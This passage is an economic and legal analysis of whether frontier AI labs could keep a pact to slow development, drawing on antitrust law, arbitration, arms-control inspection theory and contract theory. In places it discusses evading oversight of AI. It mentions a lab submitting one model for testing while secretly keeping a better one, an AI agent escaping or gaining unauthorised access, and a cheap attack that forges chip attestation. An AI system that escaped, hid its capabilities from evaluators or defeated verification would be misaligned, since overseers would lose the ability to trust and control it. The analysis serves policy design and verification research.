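Subscribers share in the general safety that a pact provides, so the labs have a reasonable argument on consumer benefit. Indispensability looks harder to show, because the Commission could ask why a fixed limit on everyone's compute was necessary when a pause after a failed test might have been enough. The Commission told the carmakers that some of their cooperation, including common standards for the AdBlue filler neck, raised no concerns. A European pact would similarly carry less legal risk if the labs agreed on a common test rather than a common pace of development.

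### What an unlawful pact loses

If a court finds the pact unlawful, it won't make a lab pay for breaking it. Article 101(2) makes prohibited agreements automatically void, and American courts refuse to order conduct that antitrust law forbids. The penalty $F$ in the two-lab contract therefore drops to zero, however strong the proof of breach. A court could enforce an audit contract as an ordinary agreement to inspect a lab's logs, but it might refuse if the inspection mainly served an illegal restraint.

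The labs could still keep to the pact to preserve future cooperation, as cartel members do. But a court might dissolve the pact, and the chance of that weakens it as much as an equal chance that outside events will end the race.

If the pact's legality is in doubt, a lab also has a respectable excuse to leave. It can say that its lawyers advised it to, and the other labs can't easily tell whether it is leaving because it fears a lawsuit or because it has just had a promising training result.

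Leniency programs also reward members for reporting an unlawful pact. Competition authorities in the United States and Europe offer immunity to the first cartel member that confesses and cooperates. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million in the emissions case because it had revealed the cartel. In the United States, a leniency recipient that cooperates with private plaintiffs can also limit what it owes them to their actual losses from its own sales. The other members face treble damages, and each can be liable for losses from the whole group's sales.

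A lab has less to gain from reporting a public pact in exchange for leniency, because the authorities already know about it. American prosecutors also usually reserve criminal charges for secret price-fixing, bid-rigging and market division. Reporting is more attractive to a lab that wants to race if the labs publish general principles but settle the real limits in private, because it can then give the authorities information they don't have.

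### When better verification backfires

Let $c$ be each lab's expected legal cost for one quarter under the pact, including lawyers' fees and expected damages. Suppose slower models cost each lab's subscribers 2 a quarter, and the plaintiffs have a one-in-three chance of winning. Treble damages would be 6, so $c$ would be 2 before lawyers' fees. If damages covered only the actual loss, $c$ would be about 0.67 before fees.

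A lab that keeps the pact now gets $10-c$. A lab that secretly races gets $16-c$, because the agreement itself is the offence and breaking it doesn't undo it. Once the pact collapses, both labs get 4 and add no further legal cost. The general condition for keeping the pact becomes

$$d^L\ \ge\ \frac{(16-c)-(10-c)}{(16-c)-4}=\frac{6}{12-c}.$$

Legal cost doesn't change the 6 that a lab gains by cheating. It weakens the pact by making its loss less painful.

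| Legal cost per quarter | Required value of $d^L$ | Highest tolerable chance that the race ends, one-quarter lag | Highest tolerable chance that the race ends, four-quarter lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 47% | 11.5% |
| 2 | 0.60 | 37% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 30% | 4.9% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 21% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 0.86 | 10% | None: the pact fails |
| 6 | 1.00 | None: the pact fails | None: the pact fails |

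The example also shows that leniency can make an otherwise stable pact fail. Let $d$ be 0.9, the lag $L$ be four quarters and $c$ be 2. The pact holds because $d^L$ is about 0.66 and needs to be only 0.60. Suppose, however, that a lab can race until the other discovers it, then report the pact and escape 20 in accumulated liability. Averaged over time, this reward has the same effect as adding $20\times(1-0.9)=2$ to the legal cost per quarter. The required value of $d^L$ rises to 0.75, so the pact fails.

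Better verification shortens the lag, but the records that convince another lab can also convince a jury. Suppose a pact with a four-quarter lag carries no legal cost. It needs a discount factor of at least 0.841. Monthly compute reports would cut the lag to one quarter and add a legal cost of $c$, so the labs would then need

$$d\ \ge\ \frac{6}{12-c}.$$

This condition is easier to meet than the 0.841 condition only if $c$ is below about 4.9. Cutting the lag to two quarters makes the pact easier to keep only if the added cost is below about 3.5. These limits are lower if the pact is already legally risky. For example, if the original pact has a legal cost of 2, a one-quarter lag helps only if the reports add less than about 3.2.

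Even within these limits, faster detection isn't always worth its legal cost. At a discount factor of 0.9, the four-quarter pact already holds, so reports with a legal cost of 3 would only reduce each lab's payoff from 10 to 7. At 0.8, the pact fails without the reports, and adding them would raise each lab's payoff from 4 to 7.

The sixth prediction was that more verifiable information never makes a contract worse, because the parties can always ignore it. This is misleading for a pact of doubtful legality. Two labs can agree to ignore a compute report, but they can't stop a subscriber's lawyer from using it to prove an unlawful agreement. This objection would disappear if a statute required the labs to pace their development, but the earlier warning that formal enforcement can weaken informal promises would still apply.

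Keeping the terms unwritten is a poor solution because courts can infer an agreement from what companies do, secrecy makes their motives look worse, and destroying relevant records can be a crime. Leaving the terms unwritten would also lengthen the detection lag.

Labs can instead look for evidence that reveals a breach without revealing business plans. A report on the compute a lab used last quarter is less sensitive than its planned release dates, and an independent auditor can report that a lab exceeded a limit without disclosing its training methods. Evidence that a lab must already produce by law is better still, because its existence doesn't suggest that competitors agreed to anything. For each reporting clause, a drafter should ask how many quarters sooner it would reveal a breach and what a plaintiff could prove with the records it creates.

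Legal cost can also change how many labs join. In the five-lab industry, two labs gain by pacing together only if $c$ is below 6, since each gets $10-c$ instead of 4. If $c$ is 7, a pair no longer paces, but three labs still get 15 each. The stable coalition therefore grows from two labs to three, assuming as before that signatories keep their word and that outsiders face no legal cost. But a pact that covers more of the market is likely to attract more lawsuits, so $c$ may rise as the third lab joins.

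## Checking whether the pact can hold across borders

An American lab that wins damages from another American lab can ask the same court system to help it collect them. If the loser is in Paris or Beijing, the winner needs help from a foreign judge, who applies different law.

### What an award against a foreign lab is worth

No treaty obliges Chinese courts to enforce American judgments, but arbitration awards are easier to enforce abroad. Under the New York Convention of 1958, courts in more than 170 countries, including the United States, China and all EU members, must enforce awards made in other member countries, with a few exceptions. A judge can't refuse just because the arbitrators misread the evidence. Labs from different countries would therefore be wise to send their disputes to arbitrators.

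One exception lets a court refuse an award that violates its own country's public policy, which can include competition law. In *Mitsubishi v. Soler* (1985), a car dealer in Puerto Rico accused Mitsubishi of conspiring to divide markets, and Mitsubishi wanted arbitrators in Japan to hear the claim. The US Supreme Court allowed this but said American courts could check, when asked to enforce the award, that the arbitrators had dealt with the antitrust claim. It also warned that it would condemn a contract that used foreign arbitrators and foreign law to take away a party's American antitrust rights.

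*Eco Swiss v. Benetton* (1999) is more worrying for a lab that wants to enforce a pact. Benetton had ended a licence to make watches under its name, and arbitrators ordered it to pay damages. It then argued that the licence illegally divided markets, although nobody had raised competition law during the arbitration. The European Court of Justice held that if a national court must annul awards that breach national public policy, it must also annul awards that conflict with what is now Article 101. A lab could therefore sign a pact, break it, lose the arbitration and only then argue that the pact was a cartel, as long as it met the national deadline for challenging the award.

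Holding the arbitration in a country with more lenient courts helps only partly. Switzerland's highest court decided in 2006 that competition law isn't part of Swiss public policy, so an award made in Geneva would probably survive a competition-law challenge there. But the winner has to collect where the loser keeps its assets, and a court in Germany or California would apply its own public policy when deciding whether to enforce the award.

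In the two-lab example, a penalty above 12 was enough when lab A could prove a breach half the time. If A then has only a 40 percent chance of persuading foreign courts to enforce the award, the penalty must exceed

$$\frac{6}{0.5\times 0.4}=30.$$

If lab B keeps only 20 within those courts' reach, its expected loss is at most 4, so no contractual penalty will deter it, however large.

### A waiver that stops at the border

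An American antitrust exemption would protect the labs only from American law. The European Commission had fined paper companies from several countries for coordinating prices, and in the *Wood Pulp* case (1988) the American companies pointed out that a US statute exempted export cartels. The European Court of Justice held that European law applied because the companies had carried out their agreement by selling to European customers. It saw no conflict with American law, which allowed the cartel but didn't require it. The Court later annulled most of the pricing findings because the evidence was weak, not because of the exemption.

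Frontier labs also sell to European customers, so a pact made in San Francisco could delay products in Europe. The European Commission could state in a letter that it won't act, as it did in 2020 for drug makers coordinating supplies during the pandemic. But that letter wouldn't bind authorities in Britain, Japan or South Korea. Chinese law also bans agreements between competitors that restrict the development of new technology, and it covers conduct abroad that harms competition in China.

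A legal requirement is a better defence against a foreign antitrust claim than permission is. Chinese vitamin C makers lost a price-fixing case in the United States and faced a judgment of about $147 million. An appeals court threw the case out in 2021 because it found that Chinese law had required them to coordinate export prices. A statute that orders labs to pace would therefore protect them better abroad than a waiver that lets them. European authorities might not accept an American order as a defence, but it would be harder for them to bring a case than if the labs had volunteered.

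### When a government steps in

A government can also order its lab to break the pact. During the Vietnam War, McDonnell Douglas delivered airliners late to Eastern Air Lines because the US government wanted military orders filled first. A jury awarded the airline about $24.5 million, but an appeals court overturned the verdict in 1976. It held that the Defense Production Act could protect the manufacturer even when officials had made informal requests rather than formal orders. A lab that raced at its government's request might have a similar defence.

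In the two-lab example, an order to race ends the pact. With a four-quarter detection lag, the pact can hold if the total chance of it ending is at most 11.5 percent per quarter. If the labs are in different countries and each government has a 4 percent chance per quarter of giving such an order, only about 4 percent remains for everything else that might end the race. If both labs were under one government, nearly 8 percent would remain.

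Governments may also bar a lab from sharing the evidence that the pact requires. American export rules cover technical information as well as goods, and showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can require a licence. China's Data Security Law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. Classification rules are stricter. If a model fails a test on nuclear weapons, the government may classify the details, and the lab then can't show them to a foreign competitor or arbitrator.

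These restrictions lengthen the detection lag even if nobody is cheating. If a report that would expose a breach within one quarter has to wait two more quarters for an export licence, the highest tolerable chance of the race ending in any given quarter falls from 47 percent to about 16 percent. A lab that stops reporting can also blame its government, and the other lab may be unable to check whether that is true.

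In November 2026, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains. They agreed to protect sensitive technology whose "theft, illicit transfer or acquisition by hostile actors" would bring a military or intelligence advantage, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks*. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the definition of sensitive technology includes software and knowledge. Detailed training logs could easily fall under this definition, so sharing them with a Chinese lab under a pact might conflict with American policy even if both labs wanted to.

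### How much an inspector may see

Labs may have good reasons to hide evidence even when the law lets them share it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) studies the same problem among states. A state could remove its rival's fear of secret cheating by admitting inspectors. That fear is the usual explanation for why arms control is rare, so the explanation must also cover why states refuse inspections.

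In their model, state A watches whether state B arms. In each period, A either offers to settle its dispute with B or takes a costly step such as war or counter-arming. B chooses whether to allow monitoring. If B accepts A's offer, it then decides in secret whether to invest in weapons. Investing costs $k$ and succeeds with probability $\lambda$. Success becomes public immediately, and A detects an unsuccessful attempt with probability $\tau$, which is higher if B has allowed monitoring.

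Let $S$ be the total value that a deal saves compared with the punishment for breaking it, and $G$ how much better off B would be armed than punished. With $d$ as the discount factor, a deal can deter secret arming only if

$$d\,[\lambda+\tau(1-\lambda)]\,S\ \ge\ d\lambda G-k.$$

The right side is what B expects to gain by cheating. On the left, $S$ is the most that A can offer B for complying, and the bracket is the chance that cheating is detected. This sets a minimum level of monitoring, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. If A's spies and satellites meet it, A and B can make a deal without inspections.

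If they don't, B has to let in inspectors, who may then learn where B is weak. Once A knows enough, it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. That sets a maximum level of monitoring, the security requirement. A deal with inspections is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. If inspectors could learn only whether B complied, some level of monitoring would always work, however tempting it was to cheat. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that the main results also hold when both sides can arm, which is closer to the position of two labs.

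The two-lab example can show both limits. Suppose A inspects B and has a chance $q$ of discovering cheating in each quarter. As with the surprise checks earlier, $q$ must be at least $(1-d)/d$ to deter B. Suppose also that inspections reveal methods worth $s$ to A in every quarter in which it races, and that B would discover A's racing after one quarter. A gets 10 by keeping the pact. If it races, it gets $16+s$ for a quarter and $4+s$ afterwards, so it keeps the pact only if

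$$s\le 12d-6.$$

The table shows which inspections satisfy both labs if more thorough checks reveal proportionally more secrets.

| Value to A of the secrets revealed by each 10-point rise in $q$ | Workable values of $q$ when $d=0.8$ | Workable values of $q$ when $d=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% to 36% | 11% to 48% |
| 2 | None | 11% to 24% |
| 4 | None | 11% to 12% |
| 5 | None | None |

More patient labs can manage with lighter inspections and are less tempted to exploit what they learn. If no number of inspections is enough to sustain the pact without revealing so much that labs exploit it, bargaining over the number won't help, and the labs need a different kind of check that reveals less.

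### Three tests of the theory

Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. To confirm the suspension, inspectors would have had to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the security office that both hid weapons work and protected him. The United States was supporting plots to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took his refusal to admit inspectors as evidence of hidden weapons. A lab that keeps an inspector out may likewise be protecting its methods rather than hiding a breach of the pact.

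Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily see it. They failed to limit air forces, because a factory making civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers. Inspections might have solved this problem, but the British feared revealing how far their stocks of war material had fallen.

During the Cold War, negotiations over a freeze on nuclear forces failed in 1964. Coe and Vaynman attribute the later success of the similar SALT I talks to better satellites. Intermediate-range missiles were mobile and harder to see from space, so limits on them needed inspections. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then decided it couldn't accept them itself. The two sides agreed on narrower inspections. At one factory, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile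 was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

These cases support the theory, but they don't show how often secrecy is the deciding factor. The arms races account for almost 40 percent of global arming over two centuries, yet Coe and Vaynman chose them partly to see how widely the theory applied. Officials who dislike inspections also have a reason to exaggerate the danger of inspections. Soviet leaders eventually concluded that their military was mostly trying to hide waste and incompetence. When a lab says an inspection would expose vital secrets, the other side should ask which secrets and who could use them.

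The model assumes that a state that has successfully armed reveals it at once, because it wants the bargaining power. This assumption fits AI developers badly, since a lab could keep a powerful AI model secret and use it to speed up its own research. The $\lambda$ in the bracket then disappears, and the pact needs better monitoring than the original condition implies.

### Inspecting training runs and weights

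Large data centres, like battleships, take a long time to build and are hard to hide. They show up in satellite images, so governments could probably monitor a limit on total computing capacity without entering the buildings. But satellite images can't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, so a limit on training would be harder to monitor, like the limits on aircraft.

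Model weights are the hardest case for inspection because the file an inspector would check is also the secret the lab needs to protect. Measuring a battleship's guns doesn't give an inspector the ship, but a competitor that copies a lab's weights can run its model. Training logs reveal less, though they may show which methods worked.

Researchers have therefore looked for checks that work like the missile sensor and confirm one fact without revealing the rest. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights they hold that does not reveal the weights themselves. The lab would later submit a record of its training run to a computing cluster that both sides trust, which would repeat parts of the run and check that the results matched the fingerprints. The other lab would learn only whether the run stayed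 within the limit. Somebody would also have to keep track of chips, or a lab could train on ones that nobody knew about.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) concludes that states could eventually combine six largely independent approaches, including security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes for whistleblowers. But many of these tools have yet to be built or thoroughly tested, and the security features in today's chips aren't reliable enough against an owner who wants to defeat them. *TEE.fail* (2025) showed that someone with equipment costing less than $1,000 could extract secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors and use them to forge proof that a computer was running in a secure mode.

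| What the pact limits | What outsiders can check now | What the check may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Number and size of data centres | Satellite images, power supply and chip purchases | Total capacity |
| Abilities of a model the lab submits | Tests of the model without access to its weights | How capable the model is |
| Size of a declared training run | The lab's logs, if an auditor may read them | Methods and plans |
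| Secret training runs | Little, apart from reports by staff and unexplained use of chips | Depends on the source |

The last row is the most serious gap. A lab can submit one model for testing and keep a better one to itself.

A third party that tells the labs only whether each complied would help, and Coe and Vaynman think such a monitor could in principle remove the trade-off. But both sides have to trust it to report cheating and keep spies out, and they might not, given that spies penetrated the inspection teams in Iraq. Any evaluator working inside several labs would also be an obvious target for spies.

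### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China announced an AI dialogue after a summit in Washington in September 2026. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments planned to meet again by November and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. It was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed both the dialogue and the channel, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

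VOA, citing Reuters, reported that the channel wasn't yet working in mid-November and that the governments still relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials. President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they would create "joint guardrails" on AI, but nobody announced what these would be or when negotiations would start, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In its own account, China promised more cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

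The most specific result concerns military decisions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Even if both sides keep the agreement, it covers only the use of AI in war and doesn't restrict what labs can train.

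Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in overseas data centres. These controls may slow Chinese labs and so give an American pact more time. But they also give Beijing a reason to see any American proposal for pacing as another attempt to hold China back. China's Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures.

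No Chinese developer has signed either of the main 2026 pacts. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that all six companies in the White House Accord are American, and NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026) lists no Chinese developer among the Paris signatories. But in May 2024, China's Zhipu AI joined Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, published at a summit in Seoul. The companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they had set themselves, but there was no penalty for breaking the promise. In January 2025, the Commerce Department added Zhipu to its Entity List, so companies now need a licence to send it controlled American technology.

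### What a domestic pact can still do

A purely American pact could still achieve a lot. Suppose four of the five labs in the running example are American and pace, while the fifth is foreign and always races. Each American lab gets 34 instead of 4. The five labs together gain 168, compared with 210 if they all paced. This assumes that the foreign lab doesn't catch up and that each lab's restraint makes everyone safer even if the others race.

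A domestic pact also avoids several of the problems above. Congress could require the labs to pace their development, and a regulator could fine them without help from a foreign court. Inspectors with security clearances could read classified test results. The trade-off between monitoring and secrecy would probably be milder, because a regulator doesn't sell a competing model, although other parts of the government might want what its inspectors learn.

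American labs can prevent accidents involving their own models, including break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, without China's consent. Better reporting at home could also make the channel with Beijing more useful. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo says both governments would first need to require major companies to report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other. He suggests unauthorised access by an AI agent as a likely trigger.

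Under the White House Accord, auditors report to each company's board. If the companies also had to send serious findings to the US government within days, US officials could warn China about an escaped agent before Chinese officials mistook it for an attack.

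## Testing the predictions on hold-up, ownership and payment

Even a purely American pact would differ from the contracts that the theory's founders studied. A power station and a coal mine each own something the other needs, and both lose if they fail to agree. Rival labs sell each other very little. They affect each other mostly by taking customers and by making the world safer or more dangerous, and they do so with or without a deal.

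This matters for three of the seven predictions: that hold-up leads parties to invest too little when their investment can't be verified, that control of assets should go to the party whose investment matters most, and that payments can make any jointly beneficial deal acceptable to all.

### Deals that affect the people who refuse them

*Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 1999) studies a principal who offers contracts to several agents, each of whom cares about the deals the others accept as well as its own. The principal must leave each agent at least as well off as it would be if it alone refused. The principal's profit is therefore all parties' total payoff minus the sum of these refusal payoffs.

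If the deals others sign don't affect a party that refuses, the principal chooses the deals that are best for the group. If that party benefits from them, each extra deal makes the remaining parties more expensive to sign up, so the principal tends to make too few. If that party is harmed by them, the principal tends to make too many. In one of Segal's examples, a firm buys its competitors' factories to raise prices. An owner who won't sell also gets the higher price, so the purchases may not happen even when they would increase the industry's total profit.

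Suppose lab A, one of the five labs in the running example, offers to pay the other four to pace, and a court enforces the deals. Each lab loses 6 by pacing, so A pays each of the four 6 and gains 12 in safety from each. A buys pacing from all four but keeps racing. If A paced too, it would lose 6 and each other lab would gain 12, but they would get that 12 even if they refused A's offer, so A can't charge them for it. The five labs end up with 188 between them, instead of the 230 they would have if A also paced.

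The shortfall is worse if each pacing lab adds only 7 to everyone's safety. A lab that paces then gives up 18 and gains 7, a net loss of 11, but A would pay it at most 7. A therefore buys no pacing, although each pacing lab would bring the group 35, more than the 18 it gives up.

Contracts that speed labs up have the opposite problem. Suppose a chip supplier sells each lab the extra computing power it needs to race. Each lab will pay up to 6, whatever the others do, so the supplier can collect 30. The labs' combined payoff falls from 230 to 20, even before they pay for the chips. The supplier can sell so much because a lab that refuses to buy still suffers from the others' purchases.

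Segal's comparison holds only if the group's payoff depends on trade only through its total amount, and it shows the direction of any error, but not that an error always occurs. He also finds that a principal can reach the best outcome by making every party's acceptance decisive, as in a clause that puts a pact into effect only if everyone signs. But such contracts become unreliable when many parties are involved and each might accidentally fail to reply. If every lab has a 5 percent chance of being unable to sign, the clause succeeds 77 percent of the time with five labs but less than 8 percent of the time with fifty. The small number of frontier developers is therefore an advantage.

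### Falling behind and hold-up

A lab that slows its development may lose its technical lead and the customers who came for it. Researchers who want to train the largest models may leave. If the lab has long contracts for computing power, it can either pay for chips it doesn't use or cancel and lose its place in the queue. These losses are hard to reverse, so they look like the sunk investments in the theory.

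However, most of them hurt the lab without any bargaining. If lab B secretly races for four quarters while A paces, A gets −2 a quarter instead of 10 because B has moved ahead, even though B hasn't demanded anything. A needs faster detection and the ability to respond, and a better bargaining position wouldn't help.

Hold-up also requires B to use A's weakness to demand new terms. Suppose A has let its training team go and would need four quarters to rebuild it, while B could start racing tomorrow. B asks to reopen the pact. If the talks fail, A gets −2 and B gets 16 in each of the next four quarters, and both get 4 a quarter after that. At a discount factor of 0.9, these payoffs average 1.9 a quarter for A and 8.1 for B. Mutual pacing is worth 20 a quarter to the pair, so an even split of the gain from agreeing gives A about 6.9 and B about 13.1, perhaps through a looser training limit for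 B. Both labs may keep pacing, but A gets about 3.1 less a quarter than under the original terms.

A can foresee this, so, like the managers in Grossman and Hart's model, it has a reason to maintain a fallback by keeping its team and chips ready, even if it never intends to race. If both labs give up the same capacity at the same time, neither gains a bargaining advantage and the split returns to 10 each. If a pact includes capacity cuts, its members should therefore make them in small, matching steps.

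Labs probably also invest too little in safety research, which is another investment that outsiders can't easily verify. If a lab publishes its results, its competitors benefit without having to bargain for them. Neither a price fixed in advance nor a change of ownership will solve this free riding. So the prediction that unverifiable investment will be too low still holds for labs, but hold-up is often not the reason, and a drafter who assumes it is will choose the wrong remedy.

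### Why a treaty might leave investment out

Hold-up can help an agreement. In *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, Battaglini and Harstad (2016) study a model in which countries pollute and invest in green technology. They find that a treaty may attract many more members if it limits emissions but does not cover investment.

In Harstad's model in *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, countries first decide whether to join a treaty. The members then agree how long it will last and how much each may emit. If they also agree on investment, at most three countries join, however patient they are.

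If the treaty leaves investment out, members invest too little just before it expires, because a country with more green technology will have to accept deeper cuts in the next treaty. Suppose five countries were expected to join and one stays out. The other four expect it to join at the next opportunity, so they sign for only one period to avoid locking themselves into a weaker treaty. A country that considered only its own interests would invest 1 unit. Each of the four would invest 4 units under a treaty that covered investment, because they would take account of the benefits to one another, but each invests only 1 under the short treaty. The country that stayed out therefore loses the benefit of 12 units of green technology, which may persuade it to join.

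This works only if the four prefer the short treaty. If technology is very cheap, they lose too much from a period of low investment, so they sign a long treaty without the fifth. If it is very expensive, they would have invested little anyway, so the fifth has little to fear from a short treaty. Harstad measures this with a ratio $x$, which compares how steeply costs rise when a country invests more with how steeply they rise when it consumes less energy. With five countries and a discount factor of 0.4 per period, all five can join if $x$ is between about 0.37 and 0.8. With a discount factor of 0.8, they can join at any value up to 1.6. Even then, a treaty with only two or three members is possible, so all five join only if they expect the larger treaty.

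For labs, the closest equivalent to green technology is probably a safety method that makes slower development less costly and also protects people outside the pact. A lab that had such a method might have to accept a tighter limit when the pact came up for renewal. But the rest of the model fits labs less well:

- Members can bind themselves to their emission limits for the whole term. Harstad defends this by citing research that found most countries comply with most environmental rules most of the time. In Battaglini and Harstad (2016), *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties*, the same two economists describe most environmental agreements as lacking effective enforcement or monitoring. Labs have no comparable record of compliance, and their limits would bind only if one of the substitutes for a court worked.
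- Investment takes long enough to pay off that members worry about the next negotiation. Eichner and Kollenbach, in a reply also titled *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, add a technology that pays off within the current period. If it is cheap enough, the threat of low investment disappears and at most three countries join. They contrast solar power, which can take less than two years to build, with offshore wind farms, which take between 4 and 13. Some safety methods take years to develop, but a lab can add a new filter in weeks.
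- Low investment by members hurts the holdout. It wouldn't if the members kept their safety methods secret.
- The holdout can come back one period later without having changed the game. A lab that races alone for a year may return with a lead that makes it demand better terms, or may not return at all.

Like the countries in the model, labs don't pay each other. But without binding limits, the result isn't a good reason to leave gaps in a safety pact. It is a reason to wait before setting the pact's length, because the larger coalition forms only if members choose the treaty's length after they know who has joined. If the length is fixed beforehand, the coalition is again limited to three members. Drafters who are still waiting for a major lab to join should therefore avoid writing a five-year term into the first draft.

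### Who should control the compute and the weights

Grossman and Hart give control to the investing party to encourage it to invest. In a safety pact, members mainly want to restrict how the others use certain assets, and the lab with the most important research may also have the most to gain by racing. Control should instead go to someone who doesn't profit when a lab races.

Two labs could train their largest models on a shared cluster and let either lab block any run above the agreed size. If neither has enough chips elsewhere to race alone, the gain of 6 from cheating disappears. But a veto also makes hold-up possible. A lab that needs its competitor's permission for everyday work is in a similar position to the chef on the yacht, who had to bargain with both the skipper and the passenger. The veto should therefore cover only runs above the limit, and each lab should keep control of the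 machines that serve its customers.

A cloud provider could also refuse to run anything above the limit. It already controls the machines, but like the chip supplier in the earlier example, it earns more when labs race. A public body or a trustee paid a fixed fee would have less reason to ignore violations.

Model weights are harder to place under outside control because a lab can hand over a copy and keep the original. The copy may help an inspector, but handing it over doesn't limit what the lab can do. To give up control, the lab would have to run the model only on someone else's machines, and their owner would then have access to the lab's most valuable secret.

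### Hostages

A lab can also hand over something that it loses if it breaks the pact. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, calls such things hostages and treats them as a way for firms to support an exchange. Parisi (2017) explains Williamson's "ugly princess" analogy, in which a besieged king who must surrender one of his two daughters gives up the less attractive one so that his enemies will be less tempted to keep her. A good hostage is worth a lot to the party that gives it and little to the party that holds it, whereas ordinary collateral is worth about the same to both.

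By this standard, model weights are a terrible hostage to give a competing lab, because the lab could use them. Even a holder with no use for a hostage may have a reason to seize it if doing so harms a competitor. For example, a ban on releasing A's next model is worth nothing to an arbitrator, but B would gain customers from it and might accuse A unfairly.

Hostages can also fail because the holder misjudges their value. Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* describes how King Stephen of England held the son of John Marshal. John broke his promise, and when the king threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he had another son and could produce more. Stephen had overestimated what the hostage was worth to his father, and was also unwilling to carry out the threat. With a cash deposit, everyone knows the amount, and taking it doesn't require anyone to do something terrible.

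How large would the deposit have to be? At a discount factor of 0.8 and with a four-quarter detection lag, $d^L$ is about 0.41, below the 0.50 that the two-lab pact needs. A lab that cheats gains 6 in each of the first four quarters, worth 17.7 today. It then loses 6 in every later quarter, worth 12.3 today. Cheating therefore leaves it 5.4 better off. If it also forfeits a deposit $H$ when the other lab discovers the breach, the pact holds if

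$$0.41\,H\ \ge\ 5.4,\qquad\text{or}\qquad H\ \ge\ 13.2.$$

That is a little more than a lab earns in one quarter of mutual pacing. The amount rises quickly with the lag.

| Detection lag | Deposit needed at a discount factor of 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 3 quarters | None |
| 4 quarters | 13.2 |
| 5 quarters | 31.6 |
| 6 quarters | 54.4 |
| 8 quarters | 119 |

The calculation assumes that the lab still regards the deposit as its own money. The lab should therefore receive the interest and get the deposit back if it leaves the pact honestly. If the money earned nothing and never came back, the lab would already have lost it, and forfeiture wouldn't deter cheating. The holder should keep the deposit for at least one full detection lag after a resignation. Otherwise, a lab that had cheated would resign and collect its deposit before the cheating was discovered.

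A deposit has an advantage over the threat to race, because an auditor could still examine the old logs and take the deposit after the race ends. A discount factor of 0.8 corresponds to a chance of about 16 percent per quarter that the race ends. If the pact provides for an audit after that point, the required deposit falls from 13.2 to about 6.7.

A five-lab pact needs much larger deposits. The other four labs would probably keep pacing after one defected, so the defector could gain 6 a quarter indefinitely, worth 30 today. The deposit alone would have to deter this, and at the same discount factor and lag it would have to be about 73. Unlike a threat to end the pact, taking the defector's deposit doesn't hurt the innocent labs, but deposits give outsiders no reason to join.

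### The small court behind a deposit

The deposits require someone to hold them, someone to decide whether a lab has forfeited its money, and someone to receive what is forfeited. Neither lab can safely do any of these jobs. If B held A's deposit and decided whether A had cheated, B could keep the money even if A had not. Parisi similarly warns that executives with generous severance terms may find a way to trigger their own dismissal.

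A bank or trustee could hold the deposits under an ordinary escrow contract, which requires it to pay out when a named arbitrator tells it to. The arbitrator would act as a small court, deciding one narrow question, such as whether a lab had exceeded its training limit. Nobody would have to force an unwilling lab to pay or pursue its assets through foreign courts, because the bank or trustee would already hold the money.

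A deposit solves the problem of collecting a penalty, but the arbitrator still needs proof of a breach. If it can establish a breach only half the time, the deposit has to double to about 26.5, just as the penalty $F$ had to rise in the original two-lab contract. A court also has to be willing to enforce the escrow contract, and it might refuse if the pact as a whole broke competition law.

The choice of recipient affects renegotiation. Baliga and Sjöström argue that renegotiation is no longer an issue when a wrongdoer pays a fine to a third party, because the fine transfers money without wasting any. A research fund that is owed 13.2 has no reason to give it up. But the two labs can still cheat the fund if it doesn't know about the breach. If only B discovers what A did, A could offer B 6.6 to keep quiet, and both would be better off than if A lost the whole deposit. The evaluators should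 therefore report directly to the arbitrator, and the fund should be a party to the escrow contract so that the labs can't cancel it without the fund's consent.

The prediction about ownership holds only in part. Control over assets still matters, but the pact should give it to a party with no stake in the race, even if that party invests nothing.

### Paying a rival to hold back

Payments matter most when labs differ. Suppose lab A loses 18 in competitive position by pacing, as before, but lab B loses 27 because it is ahead. Mutual pacing gives A 10 and B only 1, so B refuses and both get 4. Their combined payoff would be 11 if they paced, compared with 8 if they race. If A pays B 4.5 a quarter to pace, each gets 5.5 and both accept.

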